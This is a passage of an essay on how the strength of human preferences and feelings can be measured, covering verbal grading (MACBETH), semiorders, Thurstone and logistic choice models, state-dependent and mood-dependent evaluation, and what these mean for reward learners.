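The exchange condition is easy to violate by accident. The person presumably likes both the concert and the walk a lot more than staying in. If these two differences were equal, the concert and the walk would have the same value, but the person likes the concert a bit more than the walk. "A lot" must therefore cover a range of sizes, and the words don't fully determine the order of sizes within that range.

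Requiring an option halfway between any two others also means there must be infinitely many options, but a person has only finitely many ways to spend an evening. Suppes and Zinnes offer a finite alternative in which neighbouring options are equally far apart. Someone could use five such evenings, at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, as a chemist uses a set of standard weights. To place the walk, they would only need to say which two evenings it falls between, and a longer series with smaller steps would place it more precisely. But building the series requires someone to judge that differences are exactly equal, and "a bit" and "a lot" are too rough for that.

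Without equal spacing, it takes n − 1 independent equalities to determine the sizes of the n gaps between n + 1 options ordered from worst to best, since the unit is arbitrary. *Unique finite difference measurement* (1988) examines when different kinds of comparison supply enough equalities. Three evenings need just one equality, but the only one available is that the two gaps are the same size, which puts the walk at 0.5. An inequality shows only whether the walk is above or below 0.5.

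A slider with evenly spaced marks doesn't solve the problem. Suppes and Zinnes give the example of a spring balance. If we knew only which objects were heavier than others, we could still fix two points on the dial and divide the space between them evenly, but the readings would show only the order of the objects by mass.

Dana Scott and Suppes proved in 1958 that no simple finite list of axioms picks out all the finite sets of difference judgements that numbers can represent. A computer can still check a particular set of answers by writing each judgement as an inequality and searching for numbers that satisfy all of them.

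### From verbal grades to a scale: MACBETH

Carlos Bana e Costa and Jean-Claude Vansnick built the MACBETH method (Measuring Attractiveness by a Categorical Based Evaluation Technique) on this idea. *On the mathematical foundations of MACBETH* (Bana e Costa, de Corte and Vansnick, 2004) sets out its mathematics. In older techniques, people compare one difference with another, such as how much they prefer a concert to a walk with how much they prefer a walk to staying in. In MACBETH, they judge one pair of options at a time. *A career choice problem* (Bana e Costa and Chagas, 2002) uses the method to help one person decide between careers without having to produce any numbers.

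The person first ranks the options, then rates the difference in attractiveness between each pair as none, very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong or extreme. The table shows invented answers for the six pairs among four evenings, one repair to those answers, and the differences on the resulting scale.

| Pair | First answer | After repair | Difference on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concert over walk | Weak | Weak | 2 |
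| Walk over film | Weak | Weak | 2 |
| Film over staying in | Strong | Strong | 4 |
| Concert over film | Very strong | Strong | 4 |
| Walk over staying in | Strong | Strong | 6 |
| Concert over staying in | Extreme | Extreme | 8 |

The software checks the answers for consistency as they come in. Each answer in the first column looks reasonable alone, but no four numbers can fit them all. The step from walk to concert is weak and the step from staying in to film is strong, so the first is smaller. Adding the step from film to walk to both shows that the difference between concert and film must be smaller than the difference between walk and staying in. But the person put the difference between concert and film in a higher grade, which breaks the exchange condition.

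Changing one answer is enough to make them consistent. The person can lower "concert over film" from very strong to strong, as in the table, or raise "walk over staying in" from strong to very strong. Either change puts the two differences in the same grade, where MACBETH allows them to be unequal. The person chooses which answer to change, and may find on reflection that one was careless.

The software then computes a scale by linear programming, a method for finding the smallest or largest value of a quantity under a set of inequalities. It numbers the grades from 1 for very weak to 6 for extreme and sets the worst option at 0. A difference in grade i must be at least i units. If one difference is in a higher grade than another, it must be larger by at least the difference between their grade numbers, so a strong difference exceeds a weak one by at least two units. Among the scales that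 satisfy these rules, the software picks one that gives the best option the lowest possible number. In this example, staying in gets 0, the film 4, the walk 6 and the concert 8.

With the concert rescaled to 1, the walk is at 0.75 and beats the 70 per cent ticket. But the person's words did not determine that number. If staying in, the film and the concert keep their places, the walk can be anywhere between 4 and 8, or 0.5 to 1 after rescaling, without putting any difference in the wrong order. The number can also change while the order stays the same. If the person had said "moderate" wherever the repaired answers say "strong", the differences would rank exactly as before, but the lowest scale would be 0, 4, 6 and 9. The walk would then fall to 0.67 and lose to the 70 per cent ticket.

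Bana e Costa and colleagues treat the computed scale as a first proposal. The person compares the distances between options and moves any that seem wrong, within the limits that their answers allow. This is sensible, but it means that the final interval scale combines two sorts of evidence, the person's original words and their later approval of particular distances. The approval is a much finer judgement than "weak" or "strong", and someone who can't tell whether the walk belongs at 5 or at 7 may leave it at 6.

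### Differences too small to notice

MACBETH gives two options the same number if the person sees no difference between them. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, R. Duncan Luce (1956) had already shown why this can fail. Preference theory usually assumes that indifference, like preference, is transitive. Luce rejected this assumption because people cannot tell apart utilities that are very close.

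His example is a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. The person is offered 401 cups. The first contains one cube's weight of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five cubes. The person can't taste a difference that small and is indifferent between any cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, they would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but they prefer the first. A method that gives indistinguishable cups the same number would have to give all 401 the same number.

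Luce's solution was the semiorder, a preference that allows for differences too small to notice. With a threshold δ, a person prefers a to b exactly when

f(a) > f(b) + δ

and is indifferent when the two numbers lie within δ of each other. Let f fall by 1 for every extra cube, and let δ be 0.5. The person is then indifferent between one cube and 1.4, and between 1.4 and 1.8, but prefers one cube to 1.8, because that difference is 0.8. One number for each cup and a single threshold reproduce the whole pattern.

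Luce's version allowed the threshold to vary from option to option. Scott and Suppes showed in 1958 that, for a finite set of options, a constant threshold is enough if the preferences meet three conditions. *Basic Measurement Theory* explains this result with a proof. The first condition is that the person never prefers an option to itself. The second is that if they prefer a to b and c to d, they also prefer a to d or c to b. The third is that if they prefer a to b and b to c, then for any other option d, they prefer a to d or d to c. With a constant threshold, the third condition holds because a and c are more than two thresholds apart, so no option can be within one threshold of both.

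By contrast, an ordinary preference order, in which indifference is transitive, implies "virtually perfect discriminating power" (Jamison and Lau, 1973, *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*). Semiorders imply this power only between options that are far apart.

Comparisons with other options can still reveal differences that the person doesn't notice directly. In the example, one cube and 1.4 cubes seem equally good, but the person prefers one cube to 1.6 and is indifferent between 1.4 and 1.6. The cup with one cube must therefore have a higher number than the cup with 1.4. If the threshold is sharp and never moves, a coarse judge who compares enough options can rank even neighbouring cups, though real thresholds are unlikely to be that steady.

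Verbal grades fit the same scheme with a second threshold. A difference below the lower threshold is no preference, one between the thresholds is "a bit", and one above the upper threshold is "a lot". Thresholds also narrow the range of w. The first calculation used only the order of the two gaps, which gave no upper limit below 1. If the smallest noticeable difference is 0.1 on the scale from staying in to the concert, "a bit more" means that the concert leads by more than 0.1, so w lies between 0.5 and 0.9.

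A reinforcement learner that takes the action with the highest learned value has no such threshold. If one cup has a learned value of 0 and the next −0.01, it chooses the first every time. This does no harm when it only has to pick a cup, since the person doesn't mind which they get. The problem arises when rewards are added up. Sixty cups that are each better by 0.01, but that the person enjoys no more than the alternatives, add 0.6 to the return if later rewards count in full. That outweighs a single improvement of 0.55 that the person would certainly notice.

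Giving the agent a threshold can lead it, through a series of small exchanges, to a cup the person clearly dislikes. Suppose it holds the cup with one cube and accepts any cup within 0.5 of the one it has. It can move to 1.4 cubes, then to 1.8, and eventually to five. The plain maximiser would refuse the first exchange. A safer rule compares every cup with the best one available and treats those within 0.5 of it as equally good. That rule suits differences too small to notice, but not an incomplete preference, where two options may differ greatly and the person still can't say which is better.

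### Preference strength and gambles

The calculation with the concert ticket used w both as a measure of how much more the person likes the walk than staying in and as the walk's utility in a gamble. In 1954, Daniel Ellsberg's "Classic and Current Notions of 'Measurable Utility'" separated these two ideas. Economists such as William Stanley Jevons and Alfred Marshall had used utility to analyse choices without risk, while John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived utility from choices between gambles. Both kinds of utility are measured on interval scales, but mathematically the two scales need not be the same.

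*Relative Risk Aversion* (Dyer and Sarin, 1981; published in *Management Science* in 1982) illustrates a consequence of this distinction. Someone is indifferent between three oranges for certain and a gamble with equal chances of eight oranges and none. The gamble offers four oranges on average, so the usual definition makes this person risk averse. But if going from no oranges to three matters as much to them as going from three to eight, three oranges are halfway between none and eight in preference strength. The indifference is then what we would expect from someone who likes extra oranges less and less and has no feelings about risk.

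Dyer and Sarin separate the two influences by using one function, v, for preference strength and another, u, for utility in gambles. They measure how quickly extra amounts lose value by m = −v″/v′, and the usual measure of risk aversion is r = −u″/u′, where the primes stand for first and second derivatives. A person is relatively risk averse where r is larger than m, relatively risk prone where r is smaller, and relatively risk neutral where the two are equal.

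We can see the difference without derivatives by comparing the amount halfway between two prizes in preference strength with the certain amount that the person finds as good as an even gamble between them. If the halfway amount is larger, the person is relatively risk averse. For example, suppose v is the square root of the number of oranges and u is the number itself. Between 0 and 16 oranges, the halfway amount is 4, because its square root is 2, half of 4. The certain amount equal to the gamble is 8. This person is risk neutral on the usual definition, but risk seeking relative to how much they like oranges.

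In the free evening example, the distinction means that a sure walk need not beat a 50 per cent ticket. Suppose the walk has a preference strength of 0.6. If the person's utility is the square of preference strength, the walk's utility is 0.36 and they will take the 50 per cent ticket. If it is the square root, the walk's utility is about 0.77 and they will refuse even the 70 per cent ticket. They could describe their liking for the walk in the same words in both cases.

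Some theorists think the two functions should be the same. John Harsanyi argued that a person's preferences among gambles should depend only on how strongly they feel about the outcomes. Ellsberg, Peter Fishburn and others rejected this as a definition of preference strength, because the axioms for preference strength don't involve risk. Sarin found the exact condition under which the definition holds. If a coin flip decides the prize, how the person ranks differences between heads prizes must not depend on the tails prize, as long as the tails prize is the same throughout. The usual axioms of expected utility don't imply this condition, so a person can obey all of them and still have two different functions.

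Measuring preference strength without gambles is awkward too. One could ask how much someone would pay to exchange staying in for a walk, and then a walk for a concert. But people also value money, and Dyer and Sarin show that this method works only if the strength of someone's preference between evenings does not depend on how much money they have, and the strength of their preference between amounts of money does not depend on the evening. The other approach is to ask people directly how strong their preferences are, but no observed choice can confirm their answers.

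Abdellaoui and colleagues tested whether the two functions differ in practice. They measured the utility of money in four ways, one using direct judgements of preference strength and three using choices involving risk. When they analysed the choices with expected utility, the direct judgements did not differ significantly from two of the risky measures, but they did differ from the third, which used gambles with a two-thirds chance of the better prize. The team then reanalysed the data with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, in which the weight people give a probability can differ from the probability itself. This distortion is typically small near one third and largest near two thirds. Once the team allowed for it, all four measures agreed.

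This is good evidence that a large part of the apparent gap comes from how people treat probabilities and not from two kinds of liking. The fourth measure failed under expected utility, so the experiment could detect a discrepancy of that size, but it may have missed smaller ones. People also already think of money in numbers, so the result may not carry over to a feeling about a concert, though Abdellaoui and colleagues cite a study by Stalmeier and Bezembinder that found similar agreement for time spent with migraine.

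If the finding does carry over, a learner can have the right number for every evening and still choose differently from the person. Suppose the walk is worth 0.6 on both scales, and the person gives the ticket's 70 per cent chance a weight of only 0.55, so they prefer the walk. A reinforcement learner averages rewards by how often they arrive, so it values the ticket at 0.7 and takes it. To make it choose as the person would, a designer has to supply the weights as well. If the designer leaves them out because they seem to be a mistake about probability, the person will be at home on three evenings in ten when they would rather have gone for the walk.

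## Fluctuating: four reasons why an evaluation changes

Suppose the person has thirty free evenings, with the same band playing and the same path to walk each time, and goes to the concert on fifteen and for a walk on fifteen. Four explanations fit that count. The person may like the two about equally, so that small random influences decide each evening and the choices reflect noise around a stable value. They may prefer the concert when rested and the walk when tired, so the evaluation depends on their bodily or emotional state. They may have no settled preference and work one out whenever someone asks, with a result that depends on the question, which psychologists call constructing a preference. Or their taste may have changed for good, so that they went to the concert on the first fifteen evenings and walked on the rest.

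| Explanation | What would reveal it | What a learner would need |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Answers differ even when someone asks again at once, and nothing about the person or the question predicts which way | Many repeated choices to average |
| State | The preference goes with a measurable state and comes back when the state does | A reading of the state |
| Construction | Two ways of asking the same person, in the same state, give different orders | A record of the question behind each answer |
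| Lasting change of taste | The new preference persists across states and questions | More weight on recent answers |

### Noise around a stable value

Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), starts from the fact that someone who compares the same two samples of handwriting again and again doesn't always pick the same one. Thurstone, a psychologist, supposed that the impression each sample makes varies around a most common value, and that the judge picks whichever seems better at that moment. If the impressions follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then

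S₁ − S₂ = x √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the usual values of the two options, the standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much the impressions of each vary, and r is the correlation between those impressions. The proportion of choices that go to the first option determines x, which is 0 at 50 per cent and 1 at 84 per cent.

The correlation, r, represents influences such as mood that can affect both options at once. Thurstone's example is a judge in a generous mood, who sees more merit than usual in both samples. Suppose two evenings differ by 0.5 in their usual values, and the impressions of each have a standard deviation of 1. If the impressions vary independently, the person picks the better evening 64 per cent of the time. If r is 0.75, they pick it 76 per cent of the time, though each impression varies as much as before. Someone's ratings of single evenings can therefore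 vary widely while their choices between evenings stay fairly steady.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952, and Luce in 1959, developed a model that gives similar results with simpler arithmetic. In its logistic form, the probability of choosing a over b is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(a) − u(b)))

Under the logistic choice formula, people choose the option with the higher reward 55 per cent of the time when the two rewards differ by 0.2, 73 per cent when they differ by 1, and 95 per cent when they differ by 3. Developers commonly use this formula to train reward models on people's comparisons, though critics dispute its assumptions.

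Noise in a person's choices can be used to estimate how much more they value one option than another, which verbal grades leave out. If the person picks the concert over the walk 55 per cent of the time, and the walk over staying in 73 per cent of the time, the gaps in value are 0.2 and 1. On a scale where staying in is 0 and the concert is 1, the walk is then at 1/1.2, or 0.83. From the words "a bit more" and "a lot more", we could only tell that it is above 0.5. The model can also be tested. The gaps add up to 1.2, so the person should pick the concert over staying in 77 per cent of the time. If they do so 99 per cent of the time, one stable value per evening with the same noise throughout can't explain their choices.

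*Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) describes a 1951 study in which Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee found graded choices of this kind. Over several weeks, people repeatedly accepted or refused a gamble with a one-third chance of losing 5 cents and a two-thirds chance of winning a prize. One person always refused when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. In between, the acceptance rate rose steadily from 7 to 93 per cent. With a perfectly sharp threshold, it would have jumped from 0 to 100 per cent.

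Such frequencies measure how consistently a person makes a choice, not how much the choice matters. Almost everyone would take $10.01 over $10 every time, though hardly anyone cares about the cent. The same people may waver for weeks between two jobs that would lead to very different lives. In both models, the unit of value is the amount of noise, so if we double every difference in liking and also double the noise, all the frequencies stay the same.

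The noise can also differ between options. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (Thurstone, 1927) gives an example in which judges agree closely about handwriting sample A, less about B and least about C, with each standard deviation one and a half times the one before. Sample B is better than A by one of A's standard deviations, and C is better than B by one of B's. Judges then prefer B to A 71 per cent of the time and C to B equally often, even though the gap between B and C is one and a half times the gap between A and B. A reward model that assumed equal noise would give both gaps the same size.

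### Evaluations that depend on the state

A hungry person values a meal more than a full one does, and nothing about this is random. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn the idea into a rule for computing reward. The body has variables such as blood sugar and temperature, each with an ideal level or setpoint. The drive, D, measures how far the body is from its setpoints, and the reward is the reduction in drive:

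r = D(H) − D(H + K)

where H is the state of the body and K is what the outcome adds to it. Suppose the drive is the square of the shortfall, which is one of the shapes their theory allows, and a meal supplies 2 units of energy. For someone 5 units short, the meal lowers the drive from 25 to 9, so the reward is 16. For someone 2 units short, the reward is 4. For someone who has already eaten enough, the same meal overshoots the setpoint and the reward is −4.

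Unrelated needs can also change an evaluation. With several needs, the drive could be the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the shortfalls, which gives the same numbers as before when energy is the only need. A person who is 2 units short of energy and 4 units short of water would then get a reward of about 0.5 from the meal, instead of 4. Keramati and Gutkin use this property to explain why people don't play chess on an empty stomach, and a concert could lose its appeal in the same way.

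All these rewards come from one fixed rule, so the evaluations change while the goal stays the same. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, if later rewards count for less, the policy that maximises the return also minimises discounted departures from the setpoints. Without discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so an agent that nearly starved and then ate its fill would collect the same return as one that ate regularly.

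An experiment with thirsty animals shows how to tell a change of state from a change in what an animal has learned. After the animals had learned to peck a green key for water, the experimenters disconnected it and added a yellow key that delivered water to the mouth. The animals gradually stopped pecking the green key because it no longer brought water. They pecked the yellow key more as they learned what it did, then less. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, this decline occurred because the animals had drunk enough. If so, renewed thirst should bring the animals back to the yellow key but not to the green one.

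Now suppose the concert is worth 3 more than the walk when the person is rested and 1 less when they are tired, and they are tired on half the days. Compared with walking every evening, always choosing the concert gains (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. Going to the concert when rested and walking when tired gains (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. A reinforcement learner that can't observe tiredness will learn that the concert is better by 1 on average and choose it every time, so it gains 0.5 less per evening than if it chose based on tiredness.

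A system that learns by watching the person can do worse still if it mistakes the changes for noise. The person goes to the concert half the time, so a system using the logistic model would infer that they value the two options equally. If it then picked at random, it would gain only 0.5.

To choose by state, a person only needs to know which option is better in each state, and a rough feeling can provide that. The sizes 3 and 1 matter when the person has to commit in advance. If tickets sell out a month ahead, the person must decide without knowing whether they will be tired, and buying makes sense only if the gain on a good day outweighs the loss on a bad one. Judging this requires comparing feelings from two different states, so knowing which option is better in each state isn't enough.

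The learner also has to apply its knowledge in states it hasn't yet experienced. Someone who discovered a restaurant when nearly full shouldn't have to go back hungry to find out that they would enjoy it more. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) extends Keramati and Gutkin's theory with an account of how the brain adjusts previously learned values to suit its current needs.

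### Preferences that depend on the question

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) kept the options the same and changed the question. They paired bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 students imagined playing, chose a bet from each pair, and about an hour later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

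The students chose the safer bet about half the time, but 127 of them later put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal, choosing the riskier bet but pricing the safer one higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it. The students also rated the strength of each preference from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). When they chose the safer bet, their ratings averaged 3.10 if their prices later contradicted the choice and 3.06 if their prices agreed with it, so the ratings did not predict these reversals.

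Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether noise could explain the results. They supposed that each person has one true preference, which they sometimes misreport when choosing or pricing bets. From the observed frequencies they calculated p(1 − p), where p is the probability of truly preferring the safer bet. That product can't exceed 0.25, but the calculated values were between 0.27 and 0.32 in their three experiments.

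Lichtenstein and Slovic published the transcript of an interview with a student whose answers contain both noise and a reversal. He chose the safer bet all three times, pricing it at 400 points each time, but priced the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550 points. His prices for the riskier bet vary, as they would with noise, but even the lowest is above 400. Someone could exploit this by selling him the riskier bet for 550 points, letting him swap it for the safer bet, and buying that back for 400. They would gain 150 points and could then repeat the trades.

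This student was one of 14 who played for real money, and 11 of them made this kind of reversal. In interviews afterwards, six of the 11 changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so after hearing how someone could exploit them. The other two refused, insisting that their answers reflected their true feelings.

Loomes and Pogrebna separated noise from construction by asking 184 people the same questions repeatedly about two bets. One bet gave a 25 per cent chance of £50, the other an 80 per cent chance of £12. People chose between the bets eight times, chose four times between each bet and each of a range of sure sums, and stated the value of each bet four times. The sure sum that someone takes over a bet about half the time gives a value for that bet based only on choices. These values contradicted the direct choices of 13 people, 12 of them in the usual direction, while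 the stated values contradicted the direct choices of 118 people, 117 in the usual direction. Of these, 85 chose the £12 bet all eight times although they valued the £50 bet at more than £12.

People who stated a high value for one risky bet usually did so for another, with a rank correlation of 0.915. But the stated value of a risky bet had a rank correlation of only 0.165 with the value of the same bet inferred from choices. People thus seem to choose by one process and set prices by another, each fairly regular. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough for the odds. Across 49 pairs of bets in their second experiment, when the riskier bet's prize was relatively larger, more people tended to price that bet above the safer one (a correlation of 0.55), but the relative size of the prize was unrelated to how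 many people chose the riskier bet (−0.03).

A learner that stores one value for each option can't reproduce a reversal, because two numbers have only one order. A learner that stores a separate value for each option under each question could predict both answers, but it would still need a reason to act on one rather than the other. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to call either answer the true preference. Slovic's *The construction of preference* describes the view that people often construct preferences when asked for them. Some researchers go further and deny that brains hold economic values at all.

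The experiments used bets and money, and a feeling about an evening involves no odds that people could neglect. But similar influences may affect emotional evaluations, since practice in ranking or rating changed what people in the study by Pham's team would pay for DVDs. An app that asks people what they would pay may also rank the concert above the walk just because only the concert has a price.

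### Mood, and how a passing state leaves a trace

Trimmer, Paul and colleagues (2013), in *On the Evolution and Optimality of Mood States*, describe moods as fluctuating dispositions to evaluate things positively or negatively. A mood is therefore one of the states on which an evaluation can depend, but it also has causes that a reinforcement learner can compute. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, link it to prediction errors, the differences between the rewards people get and those they expected. In a game of chance that 18,420 people played on their phones, happiness depended on whether things were going better than expected and not on total winnings. A simple version treats mood, M, as a running average of prediction errors, δ:

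M ← M + η(δ − M)

where η is a fraction that determines how quickly old surprises fade. Someone who gets large rewards and fully expects them is in a neutral mood.

Mood in turn affects how good later rewards seem. Suppose a mood of +1 makes a reward of 5 feel like 6. With a step size of 0.1, ten such rewards raise a learned value from 5 to about 5.65. The value stays there after the mood passes, until new experience corrects it. Eldar and colleagues describe an experiment in which people played one set of slot machines, won or lost $7 in a draw, and then played a second set with similar chances. Among people who reported being emotionally unstable, winners later preferred the machines they played after the draw, while losers preferred the earlier ones. Participants compared both sets in the same final test, so the difference probably came from what they had learned in each mood.

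Eldar and colleagues argue that this bias is useful when rewards rise and fall together. An animal that finds more fruit than expected on several trees has reason to expect more on the next tree, and a good mood makes its expectations rise faster.

Daniel Bennett, Guy Davidson and Yael Niv generalise this account in their Integrated Advantage model (2022). The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the agent expects from its usual behaviour in the same situation:

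A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q is the value of taking action a in situation s, and V is the value of the situation itself. Mood is a running sum of advantages in which old ones fade. A prediction error is a noisy estimate of an advantage, because the errors that follow an action average out to A when the learned values are correct. But an agent can also estimate an advantage from other evidence, such as what a rejected option would have brought. This could help explain why people who imagined winning $25 on a coin toss were less pleased when the other side would have paid $50.

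It isn't settled how much expectations affect mood. Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, had 163 volunteers rate their mood throughout a lottery, a quiz or a set of puzzles. The model that best explained the ratings used outcomes without expectations. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (2026) found instead that prediction errors had a larger weight than expected values in four sets of gambling data. For gambles, its model makes mood depend on bE + c(R − E), which equals cR − (c − b)E, where R is the outcome, E is its expected value, and b and c are the weights. Expectations would cancel out if the weights were equal, but when c is larger than b, high expectations lower a person's mood for any given outcome.

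Carrillo and colleagues could calculate expectations exactly only for the lottery. They estimated them from other people's success rates for the quiz and from each person's confidence for the puzzles. These rough estimates could make expectations look less important than they are, though the same kinds of model did best in all three tasks. The effect of mood on how good an outcome seemed was not significantly different from zero on average, but their simulations showed that this effect is hard to estimate accurately from this kind of data.

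When the volunteers repeated the tasks two weeks later, some features of their changing moods proved fairly stable. In the quiz, people's baseline mood correlated at 0.59 between the two sessions, and the weight they gave to outcomes correlated at 0.57. The rate at which the effect of past outcomes faded was much less stable, at 0.22.

### Lasting change, and a learner that never settles

To show that a taste has changed for good, researchers have to measure it before the change, after it, and again once any passing mood is over. The web page *Thurstone, 1931, Fig. 20. Seriousness of delinquencies* describes a 1931 study in which 240 children compared 13 kinds of misbehaviour by how severely each deserved punishment. About a week later they watched a film about a gambler and made the comparisons again. The scale values changed, but two measurements can't show whether the change lasted.

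A constant step size lets a learner keep up with changing tastes, but its values then fluctuate even if nothing changes. To find out by how much, we can write the update as V ← (1 − α)V + αr. If the rewards are independent and have variance σ², the variance of V approaches a level v that a further update leaves unchanged:

v = (1 − α)²v + α²σ²

v = σ² · α/(2 − α)

When α is 0.1, the learned value has about 5 per cent of the rewards' variance, or 23 per cent of their standard deviation. When α is 0.5, it has a third of their variance.

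A learner like this can resemble one of Thurstone's judges. Suppose concerts bring an average reward of 6 and walks 5.5, both with a standard deviation of 2, and the learner observes both rewards every evening. The difference between the two learned values then has a standard deviation of about 0.65. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, concerts have the higher learned value on about 78 per cent of evenings. The learner's preference switches back and forth even though it always picks the option with the higher learned value and the average rewards stay the same.

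This instability differs from that of a feeling. Asked twice within a minute, with no reward in between, the learner gives the same answer, whereas a person's impression may differ each time. The learner's fluctuations are also slow. With α at 0.1, its value now and its value ten rewards later have a correlation of 0.35, so a few lucky concerts make it favour concerts for several evenings. Hunger indicates what would do a person good now, but these fluctuations reflect only which rewards happened to come last, and in that respect they are more like a series of small changes of taste than a mood.

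Designers can imitate momentary noise by making the choice random. Under the softmax rule, the probability of each action is proportional to e^(V/τ), where V is the action's value and τ sets the amount of randomness. For two actions, this is the logistic formula applied to the difference in value divided by τ. Like people, the learner often switches between options with similar values and seldom between options with very different ones. But unless its inputs include the person's tiredness, it switches just as often when the person is tired as when they are rested.

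## Pre-numerical: is there a number behind a feeling?

People can tell that one room is warmer than another without thinking of degrees, yet both rooms have a temperature. A feeling about a concert could be similar, with some amount of liking that guides the person's judgement even though they assign no number to it. Alternatively, there may be no amount until somebody asks for a rating out of five and the person makes one up. In the first case, a reinforcement learner's number for the concert can be an accurate or inaccurate measurement of the feeling. In the second, there is no amount to measure, and the number can only help to predict what the person will say or do.

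### Numbers that people report

One test is to ask people to rate their feelings and see whether the ratings predict their choices. Charpentier et al. (2016), in *Models of Affective Decision Making*, gave 56 volunteers two tasks. In the first, they picked one of two shapes, knowing that one would win or lose them a stated sum between £0.20 and £12 and the other would change nothing. They rated how happy they expected to be with a result, or how happy they were once they knew it, on a line from "extremely unhappy" to "extremely happy". In the second, they made about 300 choices between a sure amount and a 50-50 gamble, using the same sums.

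The team fitted ten different curves to each person's ratings. The best overall gave a win of x pounds the feeling

F(x) = βx^ρ

and a loss of x pounds the same feeling with a minus sign. Here β sets how steep the curve is and ρ how much it bends. For expected feelings ρ averaged 0.51, so winning £10 felt only about 1.4 times as good as winning £5. Losing a sum felt about as bad as winning it felt good.

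To predict a choice, the team multiplied each feeling by its probability and entered the results in a logistic formula, with separate weights for the sure amount, the gain and the loss. For a coin toss that wins £10 or loses £6, the average values of β and ρ give 1.39 for the gain and 1.07 for the loss before weighting. A person will therefore tend to accept the toss unless they weight losses more than 1.3 times as heavily as gains. The volunteers did give more weight to losses, but only when a gain and a loss were part of the same gamble. In 99 of 100 random splits of the data, this formula predicted choices better than five models based on the sums of money, including versions of prospect theory.

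A ranking of the outcomes could not have done this, because it would show that a win is better than nothing and a loss is worse, but not whether the win makes up for the loss. The ratings therefore contained some information about amounts as well as order. But the volunteers saw a sum in pounds before every rating and may have worked out their answers from it. Charpentier et al. partly addressed this by putting the raw ratings and the sums into one formula, where the ratings still helped to explain why people avoided losses. Even so, someone rating a walk would have no sum of money to work from.

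Satisfaction surveys come closer to feelings of that kind. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) used annual surveys from Britain, Germany and Australia in which people rated their satisfaction with their job, home, partner and health on scales of 1 to 7 or 0 to 10. People who gave lower ratings were more likely to change jobs, move house, separate or go into hospital over the next year. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single rating predicted these events better than a combined set of facts such as income, education, household size and region.

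The margins were mostly small. For changes of job in Germany, the model with the rating explained 10.3 per cent of the variation and the model with the facts explained 9.0 per cent. For moving house in Australia, the model with the facts explained more, 22.0 per cent compared with 19.5. Both models also allowed for each person's age and general tendency to leave, so the rating accounts for only part of the variation its model explained.

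Kaiser and Oswald found it more surprising that the relationship was close to a straight line. A fall from 7 to 6 raised the chance of leaving by nearly as much as a fall from 5 to 4. They conclude that people choose their answers as if they could sense a reliable scale within themselves, though nobody knows how.

The relationship between ratings and actions could be a straight line even if the steps between ratings were unequal steps of feeling. For example, the lower steps could be larger drops in feeling than the upper ones, while people reacted less and less to each further drop. Kaiser and Oswald's mathematical argument assumes only that less satisfied people leave more often, which supports the order of the ratings but not their spacing. They also don't claim that anyone consults a number for their feelings when deciding to leave.

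The spacing between grades matters when calculating an average. In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that answers in ordered grades do not determine which of two groups is happier on average. Stretching part of the happiness scale can reverse which group has the higher average, just as replacing a reward of 5 with 10 can reverse which action has the higher average.

Comparing medians avoids this problem, because stretching the scale does not change which group's middle person is happier. An ordinary reinforcement learner can't do this, because the values it learns are averages. The survey results make very uneven spacing between grades less plausible, though they don't rule it out. If the spacing were that uneven, the link between people's feelings and their readiness to leave would have to be just as uneven in the opposite direction, and this would have to hold for jobs,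 homes and partners in three countries.

Reisenzein and Junge (2024), in *Measuring the intensity of emotions*, infer the intensity of emotions from verbal comparisons instead of asking people for numbers. They regard emotions as quantities, meaning continuous magnitudes that can be added. In one of their studies, people looked at two disgusting pictures and said which was more disgusting and by how much, in six grades from "just barely noticeably more" to "extremely more". In their model, the sensed difference includes random noise, as in Thurstone's law, and thresholds separate the verbal grades. A computer searches for the intensities and thresholds that make the person's answers most likely.

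Suppose someone's liking is 2 for the walk and 2.7 for the concert, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and a sensed difference above 1 counts as "a lot". This person will say the concert is a bit better 65 per cent of the time, the concert is a lot better 27 per cent of the time, and the walk is better 8 per cent of the time. An exact and steady amount of liking can therefore produce answers that are coarse, fluctuating and free of numbers.

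The evidence for such amounts is fairly good. People's comparisons in these studies were almost perfectly transitive. The estimated intensities had an average reliability of 0.95, against 0.79 for direct ratings, and they appear to meet the central axioms of difference measurement. Some of the gain must come from more data, since ten pictures give 45 pairs to compare but only ten ratings. The model also assumes that there is an amount to estimate. We would expect orderly answers if people had amounts of disgust, but people might produce such answers in other ways. Comparisons alone also don't fix the zero point, so Reisenzein and Junge took it from the direct ratings.

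### Emotions as quantities in a reward learner

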